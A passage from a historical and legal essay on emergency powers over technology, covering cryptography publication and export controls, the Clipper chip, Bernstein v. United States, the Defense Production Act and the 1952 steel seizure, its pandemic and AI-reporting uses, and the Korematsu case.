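Inman acknowledged that he could not stop anyone from publishing except through patent and export law. He wanted a power like the born-secret rule for nuclear data. In a January 1979 speech, he warned that unrestrained public work on codes could seriously damage the government's ability to read foreign messages and protect its own. David Kahn, a historian of codes, told Congress there should be no limits on studying cryptography, and Davida agreed.

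Congress did not pass the law Inman wanted. In February 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to ignore any changes the agency suggested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints were unnecessary and would damage research.

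The agency seems to have asked for few changes, and many researchers stopped submitting papers to it during the 1980s. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle. The company complied, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet and was not prosecuted. Like the physicists' self-censorship in 1940, the arrangement depended on everyone with a copy agreeing to it, but far fewer cryptographers were convinced of the danger.

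### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The dispute soon spread to other sciences. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers scheduled for an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew about a hundred of them. That September a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*.

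The panel, some of whose members had seen classified evidence, accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, some of it militarily important. But it found that very little had come from universities or open publications. Theft, illegal sales and legal trade in equipment were far more important sources. A published paper rarely conveys the practical skill needed to make something, while open criticism helps American scientists find mistakes and move faster. The panel used the phrase "security by accomplishment" for the idea that the country was safer staying ahead than hiding what it knew.

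It proposed that the government leave university research unrestricted unless a technology met all of four conditions:

- it was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

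The government could still classify work where secrecy was clearly necessary. For the few unclassified projects that met all four conditions, the panel suggested mild measures, such as letting the sponsoring agency see a manuscript when the author sent it to a journal.

These conditions are stricter than any that Congress had written into the Invention Secrecy Act. The fourth is especially demanding because it covers both whether disclosure would do harm and whether secrecy would be effective. Secrecy for Davida's device would have failed this condition, since the material was already in print.

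President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning when he issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify it where security requires control. Officials may not create a category of unclassified research that scientists must still withhold.

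The directive exempts restrictions in existing statutes, so it did not change the nuclear, patent and export laws. It also does not cover industrial development. Because it is not legislation, a later president could revoke it, although George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed it in 2001. It gave university cryptographers some protection for their papers but did little for companies that wanted to sell encryption software.

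### Software on the munitions list

The State Department listed encryption software as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks, so a company needed an arms licence to export it. Under a 1992 arrangement, companies could export mass-market programs with little delay if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and each additional bit doubles the number. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying values on about 120 computers.

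Companies often disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so some sold the weaker export version in the United States too. Export rules could therefore lower security inside the country, even though Americans were free to use any encryption.

In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with pages of printed code, but refused to allow the export of a disk containing the same code. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program Pretty Good Privacy had spread abroad over the internet, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

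### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, a trillion times harder to guess than a 40-bit one. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and police with legal authority could obtain both parts. Nobody had to buy the chip, but officials hoped that large government orders would lower its price and make it the standard.

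Supporters of key escrow predicted that without it, criminals and terrorists would soon hold conversations that investigators could not decrypt even with a court order. Opponents predicted that criminals would avoid a chip designed to allow wiretapping, that foreigners would refuse to buy it, and that a store of everybody's keys would attract thieves. They also distrusted the cipher because its design was secret.

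In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. Each message carried a field that let police identify the chip and recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum was meant to prove that the field was genuine. Because the checksum had only 65,536 possible values, a user could try random fields until a false one passed, which took under an hour on average. The user could then use the encryption without police being able to recover the key. Few private customers wanted Clipper anyway, as its critics had predicted, and the administration had effectively given it up by 1996. Because so few people used the chip, the critics' warning about stolen keys was never tested.

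### *Bernstein v. United States*

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 the State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it where foreigners could get it. He sued in 1995, claiming that the government was censoring his work.

Government lawyers answered that code is a device that a person can run without understanding it, so the rules dealt with what the program did, not what its author wanted to say. Bernstein replied that programmers read source code, the form in which people write programs, and use it to explain ideas precisely. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with him in 1996 and again in 1997. A judge in Washington had sided with the government in a similar suit over Schneier's disk.

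On 6 May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that the licensing system was a prior restraint on scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion, and lacked firm deadlines and adequate judicial review. The majority did not rule out all restrictions on encryption. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought source code was usually a tool and only occasionally a means of expression.

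In September the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules before a rehearing took place, and the suit ended in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. As in the *Progressive* affair, the government backed down before a higher court could issue a binding ruling. *Bernstein* is therefore famous but has little force as a legal precedent. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

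### Relaxation and the predictions

A National Research Council panel had already undercut the official position in 1996. Most of its members received classified briefings, and the panel concluded that the public could debate the main questions without access to classified information. It judged that wider use of encryption would do the country more good than harm, because it would protect businesses and public networks from spies and thieves.

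The Clinton administration relaxed the rules in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in access to keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products. The same year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's suit, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export products with keys of any length to most private customers after one technical review, and let programmers post free source code if they notified the government.

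The industry was right that foreign rivals already offered strong encryption. American firms still went on to dominate the software market, so either the danger to them was smaller than they said or the export rules were relaxed in time. The critics' warning about weak products proved right in 2015, when researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak "export" keys of the 1990s and that an attacker could force a connection to use them.

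Intelligence officials had feared losing access to foreign messages, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was still collecting communications on an enormous scale, partly by weakening or bypassing commercial encryption. Its work had probably become harder and more expensive, but nobody outside the agency can say by how much. The police had a stronger case than the evidence available in 2000 could show. For years afterwards encryption rarely defeated a court-ordered wiretap, but investigators often encountered it once phones and messaging services began encrypting data by default in the 2010s.

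These officials said that the country would lose valuable intelligence and that some criminals would escape, not that the nation would perish. Those harms are serious, and for two decades the prospect of them was enough for the government to restrict a technology that protected ordinary people's money and privacy.

### Twenty-four years of emergency

When encryption moved to the Commerce Department's export control list in 1996, no ordinary statute authorized the list. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had expired in 1994, and Clinton had kept its regulations in force by declaring a national emergency under IEEPA, the 1977 law on foreign transactions.

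An earlier act had also lapsed, in 1976, and President Gerald Ford relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 instead. Walter and Frances Spawr, who had sold laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during the gap, later argued that no valid law had forbidden the sales. The Ninth Circuit upheld their convictions in 1982. It accepted old emergency declarations, including Truman's of 1950, as sufficient and declined to consider whether the emergency still existed, though Holmes had been willing to consider that question in a 1924 case about rents.

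Congress also let the controls lapse repeatedly in the 1980s, and presidents filled each gap by declaring a national emergency. Harris and Bialos put "National Emergency" in quotation marks when discussing the practice in *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls*. Clinton declared an emergency in August 1994. His periodic report on it describes the threat as "caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act of 1979" (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report on the National Emergency*, The American Presidency Project).

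In November 2000 Congress revived the act until the following August, partly to raise the penalties for breaking it. This removed the stated cause of the emergency, but the declaration stayed in force until Bush ended it by an order of 4 April 2001, according to his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report*. In August 2001 the act expired again and Bush declared a new emergency, which he and his successors renewed every year until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Apart from the ten months when the act was back in force, dual-use export controls had depended on emergency powers for nearly 24 years.

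Presidents had a reasonable defence for keeping the export rules in force after the statute expired. Without the rules, a company could have shipped sensitive equipment to a hostile government before Congress acted. Congress had earlier authorised most of the rules, and legislators knew that presidents were continuing them and could have stopped this. Most members who let the statute expire disagreed about its details but did not want unrestricted trade in missile parts.

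But the lapse was hardly an emergency in the ordinary sense. Congress had written the expiry date into the law, so the lapse was not sudden. Sensitive exports posed a real danger, but no greater a danger than before the statute expired. The president's authority had changed, and "emergency" had come to mean a gap in legislation that only Congress could close.

The period from 1994 to 2018 therefore mostly reflects Congress's failure to pass a bill, rather than a national need for extraordinary power over technology. Congress had set expiry dates so that it would have to reconsider the controls, but presidents weakened that safeguard by keeping the controls in force after the dates passed. The 2018 act has no expiry date.

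## 1950–2023: the Defense Production Act and the steel seizure

When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, most of the US government's wartime powers over industry had lapsed. President Truman asked Congress to let him requisition property and direct scarce goods to arms makers. Congress granted both powers in the Defense Production Act of 8 September 1950, and added controls over prices, wages and labour disputes that he had not requested. The price controls helped cause a dispute in the steel industry, and Truman's response led to the best-known American ruling on emergency power.

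### The seven titles

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces the act to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. The act originally had seven titles. Testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the dates when four of them lapsed.

| Title | What it let the president do | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defence orders first and allocate scarce goods | In force |
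| II | Requisition property | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
| III | Use loans and purchases to expand production | In force |
| IV | Control prices and wages | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
| VI | Restrict consumer and property credit | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
| VII | Gather information, arrange voluntary agreements and use other general powers | In force |

Shortly before the Korean armistice of July 1953, Congress let four titles of the Defense Production Act lapse, including the act's harshest controls. It did not formally repeal the titles until 2009.

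Under Title I, an agency can give a contract one of two priority ratings, DO or the higher DX. The firm must normally accept the order, deliver it ahead of unrated ones, and put the same rating on its own orders to suppliers, so the priority extends down the supply chain. A firm that wilfully refuses commits a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The act shields a firm from damages if obeying makes it late with another customer's order.

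The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, according to Cecire's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* (2025). Most are part of routine purchasing. Allocation is much rarer. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption to civilian buyers.

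Under Title III, the government uses money rather than orders. It can lend to a manufacturer, guarantee its loans, promise to buy its output or install equipment in its plant. Title VII lets competing firms plan together without breaking antitrust law. It also lets the government keep a reserve of business executives for emergencies and block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a few provisions never expire, including the rules on foreign takeovers and a ban on using the act to control wages or prices without Congress's prior approval. The ban on reviving Title IV's controls is therefore more durable than the powers Congress kept, which expire unless renewed.

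### The steel dispute

In November 1951 the United Steelworkers union sought a new contract. The steel companies wanted the government to approve steep price increases to cover the cost, and talks stalled when price officials cut back the companies' request, according to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*. In December Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postponed its strike. The board issued its recommendations on 20 March 1952, which the union accepted and the companies rejected.

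The union called a national strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April. A few hours before the deadline, Truman issued Executive Order 10340, directing Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to run them for the government. Little changed inside the mills, but the owners could no longer decide whether to hold out against the union.

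Truman said in his order that a stoppage would "immediately jeopardize and imperil our national defense" and add to the danger facing soldiers in Korea. Nearly all weapons contained steel, he wrote, and the atomic energy programme needed it too. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, supported this with a sworn statement that military products used 84 per cent of the country's output of certain alloy steels and that ammunition took 35 per cent of another type. Four-fifths of that ammunition was going to Korea.

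The companies did not contradict these figures. But TIME's *STEEL*, an article from before the long strike that survives in an anonymous repost, reported that steel was plentiful and that a Cleveland truck maker was buying steel sheets at 10 per cent below the legal maximum price. This is weak evidence against Lovett, because truck makers and shell makers need different kinds of steel, but it suggests that the general shortage had eased.

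The government had also helped create the emergency. Truman told Congress that he could have kept the mills open by granting the companies a large price increase, but that this would have wrecked his effort to control inflation. Although that was a respectable reason to refuse, it means he seized the mills partly to protect a price policy.

### Powers Truman did not use

Congress had given Truman at least three other ways to deal with the dispute. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 allowed him to seek a court order delaying the strike for up to 80 days. Title II of the Defense Production Act let him condemn property through the courts. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him place compulsory orders with manufacturers and take over plants that failed to fill them.

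Truman thought a Taft–Hartley order would be unfair because the union had already postponed its strike for 99 days and its members would have had to keep working without a pay rise. Government lawyers called the condemnation procedure in Title II "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", but gave no reason for ignoring the Selective Service Act. Justice Tom Clark found that in September 1918, under an earlier law of the same kind, the War Department had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania factory and seized it the same day, so the need for speed is a weak reason for acting without a statute.

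### Black's opinion

The companies sued. A government lawyer cited no statute and told the trial court that the president had an inherent power to seize the mills. Judge David Pine rejected this argument on 30 April and ordered the government to stop. An appeals court suspended his order the same day.

On 2 June 1952, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, began from the rule that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures to prevent strikes.

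Black then found nothing in the Constitution to support Truman's order. The president commands the armed forces, but Black did not think this let him take private property at home to stop a labour dispute. He called that "a job for the Nation's lawmakers". The president must also see that the laws are carried out, but Truman's order carried out his own policy. Black therefore regarded it as lawmaking, which the Constitution gives to Congress "in both good and bad times".

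The government also argued that earlier presidents had seized businesses without permission from Congress. Black replied that even if they had, Congress had not lost its power as a result. This limits the use of historical analogies in court, because past seizures do not by themselves make a new one lawful.

### Jackson's three categories

Later courts and lawyers have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power varied with what Congress had done, and sorted cases into three categories that he admitted were somewhat oversimplified.

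1. When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest. Jackson cited *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Court upheld a ban on arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay that Congress had allowed Franklin Roosevelt to impose.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" and the outcome depends heavily on events. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the Civil War. The Constitution permits suspension in a rebellion but does not clearly say who may order it, and Congress ratified his action in 1863.
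3. When the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He can succeed only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Roosevelt tried to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission for reasons that Congress had not allowed, and in 1935 the Court ruled against him.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had laid down other procedures and Truman took the mills without using any of them. The categories leave room for argument, since a lawyer who finds implied permission in a statute may move a case from the third category to the first. But they improve on a choice between Theodore Roosevelt's broad view of presidential power and Taft's narrow one, because they direct attention to what Congress did.

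In June 1941, Roosevelt had seized a strike-bound aircraft factory in California, and Jackson, then Attorney General, had defended the seizure. The government now cited that defence as a precedent. Jackson answered that the cases were different because the aircraft company had contracts with the government, its owners had practically agreed to the seizure, and the strike broke the union's own agreement. He added that even if the cases had been alike, his "earlier partisan advocacy" should not bind him as a judge.

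Jackson distrusted emergency powers not granted by legislation. He suspected that the framers of the Constitution had realised such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's Weimar constitution allowed its president to suspend rights without parliament's consent, and governments invoked this power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler used it to end those rights permanently. Britain fought both world wars under sweeping powers, but Parliament granted them and could dismiss the ministers who used them. Jackson did not consider these examples conclusive, but they support his preference for having one institution grant an emergency power and another use it.

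### Vinson's dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by two colleagues, based his argument on the gravity of the danger. He wrote that "those who suggest that this is a case involving extraordinary powers" should remember that the times were extraordinary too. American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties in Korea, and the Soviet Union had the world's largest air force. Congress had declared that the country was in "a struggle for survival" and had raised annual military spending from an average of less than $13 billion before the war to $60 billion.

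Vinson reasoned that Congress had ordered a huge military programme, which needed steel, and that the president had a duty to carry it out. Truman had therefore acted to save the programme until Congress could decide what to do. He had reported to Congress the next morning and said he would accept its decision, but Congress had done nothing. In Vinson's view, the majority had turned the president into "an automaton impotent to exercise the powers of Government" at a moment when national survival might be at stake.

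Vinson supported this with a long list of precedents. Lincoln had seized the railway and telegraph lines leading to Washington, and Congress had later confirmed his power to do so. William Howard Taft had withdrawn public oil lands from sale in 1909, although a statute allowed citizens to buy them, and the Court had upheld him. John W. Davis, who now represented the steel companies, had defended Taft's action, and Vinson quoted Davis's old brief against him at length.

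In his dissent, Vinson described the danger well but was less convincing about the need for this particular remedy. A country might be in a struggle for survival without having to seize its steel mills by executive order, especially when other legal tools were available. Vinson also moved rather quickly from a strike to the survival of the republic. The strike would have threatened the republic only if it had lasted long enough to weaken the military build-up and an enemy had then exploited that weakness in a major war. Judge Warren later used similar reasoning to connect a magazine article to nuclear annihilation.

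### Fifty-three days without an agreement

The steelworkers went on strike on the day of the ruling and stayed out for 53 days, until 24 July. The case is valuable evidence because historians can rarely see what would have happened without an emergency measure. Here the Court ended the seizure, and the strike that Truman had tried to prevent took place.

*Everybody's Business* (1952), an editorial in the trade journal *Plating*, said that the country had lost several million tons of steel in the strike and that 650,000 steelworkers had gone without wages, though a more common figure for the number of strikers is about 560,000. The union settled on much the same terms it had proposed four months earlier.

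The strike did less military harm than the government's lawyers had predicted when they told the courts that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation. Eight days into the strike, Truman (1952) said in *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* that "We should be able to meet our most critical military needs", because both sides had promised to keep essential military steel moving. He did not expect to meet all the needs of the wider defence programme, which included new arms factories and atomic plants.

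By July, Lovett was comparing the damage to production with that of enemy bombing. He had an interest in pressing for a settlement, but the loss of steel was real and probably delayed some weapons. There is no good evidence that troops in Korea ran out of ammunition because of the strike. The strike therefore did not create the immediate danger to the nation that had been forecast, though the forecast of harm to the rearmament programme was at least partly right.

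In defence of the seizure, Truman could not have counted in April on the promise to protect military production, because it came after the strike had begun. But the promise suggests that he could have sought an arrangement for military steel before taking over most of an industry.

In the same message, Truman asked Congress to authorise him to seize the mills. The Senate refused by 47 votes to 32, then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft–Hartley Act instead, which he never did. Congress had a second chance to grant the power while the mills were closed and the war was still going on, and did not consider the danger great enough to do so.

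### What the Court did and did not decide

The Court denied Truman the power to seize the steel mills, which Congress had not granted him. The ruling did not bar Congress from granting that power, and Black wrote that Congress's authority to adopt such a policy was "beyond question". Truman could have lawfully taken some plants under existing statutes that he had chosen not to use.

The Court struck down the president's order. Cecire writes that it struck down the act's seizure provision, but that provision, Title II, remained law for another year. The selective service law still has its clause on plants that refuse compulsory orders.

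The Court did not hold that a graver threat would have changed the result, and Black's reference to "good and bad times" suggests that it would not have. Justice Harold Burton joined Black's opinion but wrote separately that the country was not facing "an imminent invasion or threatened attack", and left open what a president might do if it were. Clark agreed only with the outcome, and thought that where Congress has set no procedure, the president's power "depends upon the gravity of the situation confronting the nation".

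Burton, Clark and the three dissenters would have made a majority of five. They might have upheld a seizure during an invasion, at least if Congress had said nothing about how to respond. But they never voted on such a case, so anyone who cites *Youngstown* for an exception in matters of survival is relying on a question that two justices left open.

### How "national defense" grew

After 1953 the act became less coercive but came to cover many more subjects. A president can use its main powers only for the "national defense", and *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes how Congress broadened that term. In 1950 the term covered little beyond military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001. The definition now also includes homeland security,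 stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity".

Presidents sometimes used the act for new purposes before Congress amended it to cover them. Gerald Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline several years before Congress added energy to the definition. Jimmy Carter, who called the energy crisis "the moral equivalent of war", used it to pay for research into synthetic fuels.

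In January 2001 natural gas suppliers threatened to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility, because they doubted that it could pay. Bill Clinton's administration used the Defense Production Act together with a natural gas law to make them continue. George W. Bush briefly extended the orders, then let them lapse in early February. Much of northern California depended on the gas, but critics in Congress doubted that a utility's credit problems had much to do with defence.

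### COVID-19 supplies

According to Cecire, the government used the act more widely during the COVID-19 pandemic than at any time since the Korean War. In March 2020 Donald Trump told his health secretary to make General Motors accept and prioritise government orders for ventilators. His administration issued similar orders to other ventilator makers and used the act to obtain N95 masks from 3M. It also used allocation powers to keep some masks and other protective equipment from leaving the country. Trump and Joe Biden later used priority ratings to get vaccine makers their supplies sooner.

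The Department of Health and Human Services also began making investments under Title III, which only the Defense Department had been using before the pandemic. These investments probably increased the total supply more than priority ratings did, because they could add production lines for goods such as masks, while ratings only changed the order in which buyers were served.

The ventilator order is hard to assess. General Motors had already announced plans to build ventilators with a smaller company, Ventec, so the order may have changed little. By the time General Motors had delivered 30,000 ventilators at the end of the summer, doctors needed fewer than officials had feared, and many went into the national stockpile. Officials still had good reason to order them in March, when hospitals in Italy and New York were running short of equipment.

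The wider record was mixed. Cecire cites government auditors who found that agencies applied the act inconsistently and missed opportunities to use it. Federal officials also reportedly interfered with supplies that states and private buyers had arranged.

Mehra accepts the use of the act for vaccines and ventilators but objects to Trump's April 2020 order to keep meat-processing plants open, because trouble at those plants affected only one part of a varied food industry and people could eat something else. This is a fair argument if the test is national survival, but that test may be too strict for a statute that defines critical infrastructure to include systems vital to "public health or safety". The order also carried health risks that shortage figures do not measure, since meat plants were sites of serious outbreaks.

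### Infant formula

In February 2022 Abbott closed the country's largest infant formula plant because of contamination. In May, as shelves emptied, Biden used the act to require suppliers of key ingredients to serve formula makers first.

Mehra argues that this was outside the act's scope because many families could switch to another brand, and that federal regulation had already left the market with too few producers. Officials had also had three months to act before the shortage became severe. The argument about regulation is stronger than the one about scope, because some infants need specialised formulas that few companies make, and a different brand did not help them. As in the steel dispute, earlier government policy had made the emergency worse, and an emergency power let the government respond to the emergency without changing that policy.

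### The AI reporting duty

On 30 October 2023 Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of artificial intelligence. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly applicable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control.

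Companies had to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they protected that work from theft and sabotage;
- who owned the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do dangerous things.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No model known at the time had used that many. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and capacity of very large computing clusters.

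This was a demand for information, the mildest control on the scale set out earlier. The order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The reporting duty was based on a Title VII power to obtain information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Mehra considers the duty an overreach because presidents had traditionally used the act to obtain goods, and because the order dealt with speculative future dangers and social harms such as discrimination and job losses.

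The objection about social harms is weaker than it looks, because the reporting duty dealt with security risks and those harms appear in the order's general statements of policy. A government also needs some information about an industry to judge what that industry could contribute to defence, or whether a foreign state could steal its products.

Mehra has a stronger argument about the continuing nature of the duty. An occasional survey of industrial capacity is clearly within the Title VII power, but permanent reporting on safety tests comes closer to ordinary regulation of a product. No court decided the matter. A court would have had to choose between Jackson's first category and his third, and that choice would have depended almost entirely on how broadly it read the statute.

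### Useful breadth, or an act without an emergency

Cecire makes a good historical case for a broad reading. In 1950 Congress wanted to mobilise the whole civilian economy, so using the act against the pandemic may be closer to its original purpose than using it mostly for military purchasing, as the government did for decades. A broad reading also makes practical sense. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, around thirty times as many as died in the Korean War, and a law that could speed up the delivery of shells but not vaccines would have protected them poorly. Congress also approved each expansion of the definition, which answers much of the constitutional objection that defeated Truman.

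Grabow argues that the resulting law lets administrations of both parties subsidise industries they favour. His concern applies most strongly to Title III subsidies, because they rarely injure an owner who will sue, as the steel companies did, and almost any important industry has some link to defence. Priority orders at least give the customers they delay a reason to complain.

Both sides are partly right, because the act was never purely an emergency law. It allows the government to prepare for war in peacetime, so its use is bound to extend well beyond emergencies. But a use that Congress has authorised may still have nothing to do with an emergency, and the hundreds of thousands of rated orders each year suggest routine administration more than national danger.

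Congress has also watched the act less closely than it once did. The joint committee it created in 1950 to supervise the act has had no staff budget since 1977. The banking committees still oversee the act, largely because the original law controlled prices and credit.

The Defense Production Act lapsed from 1990 to 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War. During the lapse, President George H. W. Bush relied partly on the selective service law that Truman had not used in 1952 to give military orders priority.

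## 1944–2026: legal tests of whether an emergency is grave enough

Courts have seldom had to judge how grave an emergency was when a government took over a technology. In the steel case, for example, the justices mainly asked whether Congress had authorised the seizure. Courts have faced the question more directly when governments detained people, and the tests from those cases are the closest the law has to a general standard.

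### *Korematsu* and military necessity

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorised military commanders to exclude anyone they chose from areas they designated. In March Congress made it a crime to disobey their orders. General John DeWitt, who commanded the western states, then ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave the Pacific coast. The orders covered about 112,000 people, some 70,000 of them American citizens, and the Army sent most of them to guarded camps. Fred Korematsu, a welder born in California, stayed in his home area, and a federal court convicted him.

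In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction by six votes to three. The government claimed that some Japanese Americans might spy for Japan or commit sabotage while the West Coast was at risk of invasion, and that the Army could not separate them from the loyal majority in time.

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), Justice Hugo Black, who later wrote the Court's opinion in the steel case, said that courts must give racial restrictions "the most rigid scrutiny" and that only "the gravest imminent danger to the public safety" could justify forcing people from their homes. He then accepted that the danger met this standard because the military authorities had concluded that it did. Korematsu argued that any danger of invasion had passed by May 1942, but Black rejected this without discussing the evidence. He cited *Chastleton*, in which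 Holmes had insisted that judges may check whether an emergency exists, but he did not make that check himself.

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, thought the Army's own timetable cast doubt on its claim of urgency. Nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and the last people left almost eleven months after the attack. In Britain, tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months and interned only 2,000. Murphy also noted that nobody of Japanese ancestry had been charged with spying or sabotage after Pearl Harbor while still free. DeWitt's report called the absence of sabotage a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come, reasoning that left no evidence that could count against the threat.

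### What the government's files contained

In the early 1980s the legal historian Peter Irons and the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found wartime documents that contradicted DeWitt. Korematsu used them to ask a federal court in San Francisco to set his conviction aside. The case went to Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, who later ruled for Daniel Bernstein on encryption.

DeWitt had alleged that Japanese Americans were using illegal radio transmitters and signalling to ships from the shore. As in the First World War, the secret transmitters seem not to have existed. The Federal Communications Commission had told DeWitt in detail that it had found no illegal transmissions, and the FBI also contradicted him. In a September 1944 memorandum, Edward Ennis, a senior Justice Department lawyer, described the "wilful historical inaccuracies" of DeWitt's report and urged his superiors to correct them.

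Patel (1984), in *Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction*, traced how the government's lawyers rewrote a footnote that would have warned the Supreme Court:

- The first draft said that DeWitt's account conflicted with "information in the possession of the Department of Justice".
- The Solicitor General, Charles Fahy, who represented the government before the Court, changed this to a conflict with the department's "views".
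- The printed brief did not mention a conflict at all, and said only that the government relied on the report for facts that the brief itself recited.

Patel found that the government had "knowingly withheld information" on the critical issue of military necessity, and she set the conviction aside. She thought no one could say whether the Supreme Court would have ruled differently with a full record. In 2011 Neal Katyal, then acting Solicitor General, acknowledged a further omission. He wrote in *Confession of Error* that Fahy had known of a naval intelligence report which found that few Japanese Americans were potentially dangerous and that the most dangerous were already in custody or known to the authorities. Department lawyers had warned Fahy that staying silent about the report might amount to suppressing evidence.

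The concealment does not fully excuse the Court, because the majority had enough information in 1944 to ask harder questions. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in his dissent that there was "sharp controversy" about DeWitt's report and that no court had taken evidence on whether the orders were necessary.

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), Justice Jackson doubted that courts could test the Army's reasons, because they cannot obtain or evaluate military secrets in wartime. He would have freed Korematsu without judging those reasons. He feared that a ruling in the Army's favour would lie around "like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need. Barrett (2005), in *Justice Jackson's Korematsu Dissent*, praises his candour about the weakness of civilian courts in wartime. Barrett describes that weakness fairly, but Jackson's approach offers little to people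 whom soldiers remove by force without bringing them to court.

Patel could correct errors of fact but not of law, so the Supreme Court's ruling stood. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each surviving internee $20,000. In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* had been wrong from the day the Court decided it, although he wrote this in an opinion upholding a travel ban.

*Korematsu* is the standard warning against trusting official claims of emergency because the legal test was strict and failed anyway. Congress had authorised the exclusion, and the Court said it would examine the reasons closely. Neither safeguard helped, because the judges relied on the people who had issued the order to say whether it was necessary. Secret technologies raise the same difficulty. The editors of *The Progressive*, for example, could not see the evidence against their own article.

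### Lawless and the life of the nation

After the war, European governments set a threshold for emergencies in Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950. The article allows derogation, a state's formal suspension of some treaty rights. According to the text reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, there must be a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and a government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must also respect its other obligations under international law. Some rights, including freedom from torture and slavery, remain in force whatever the emergency.

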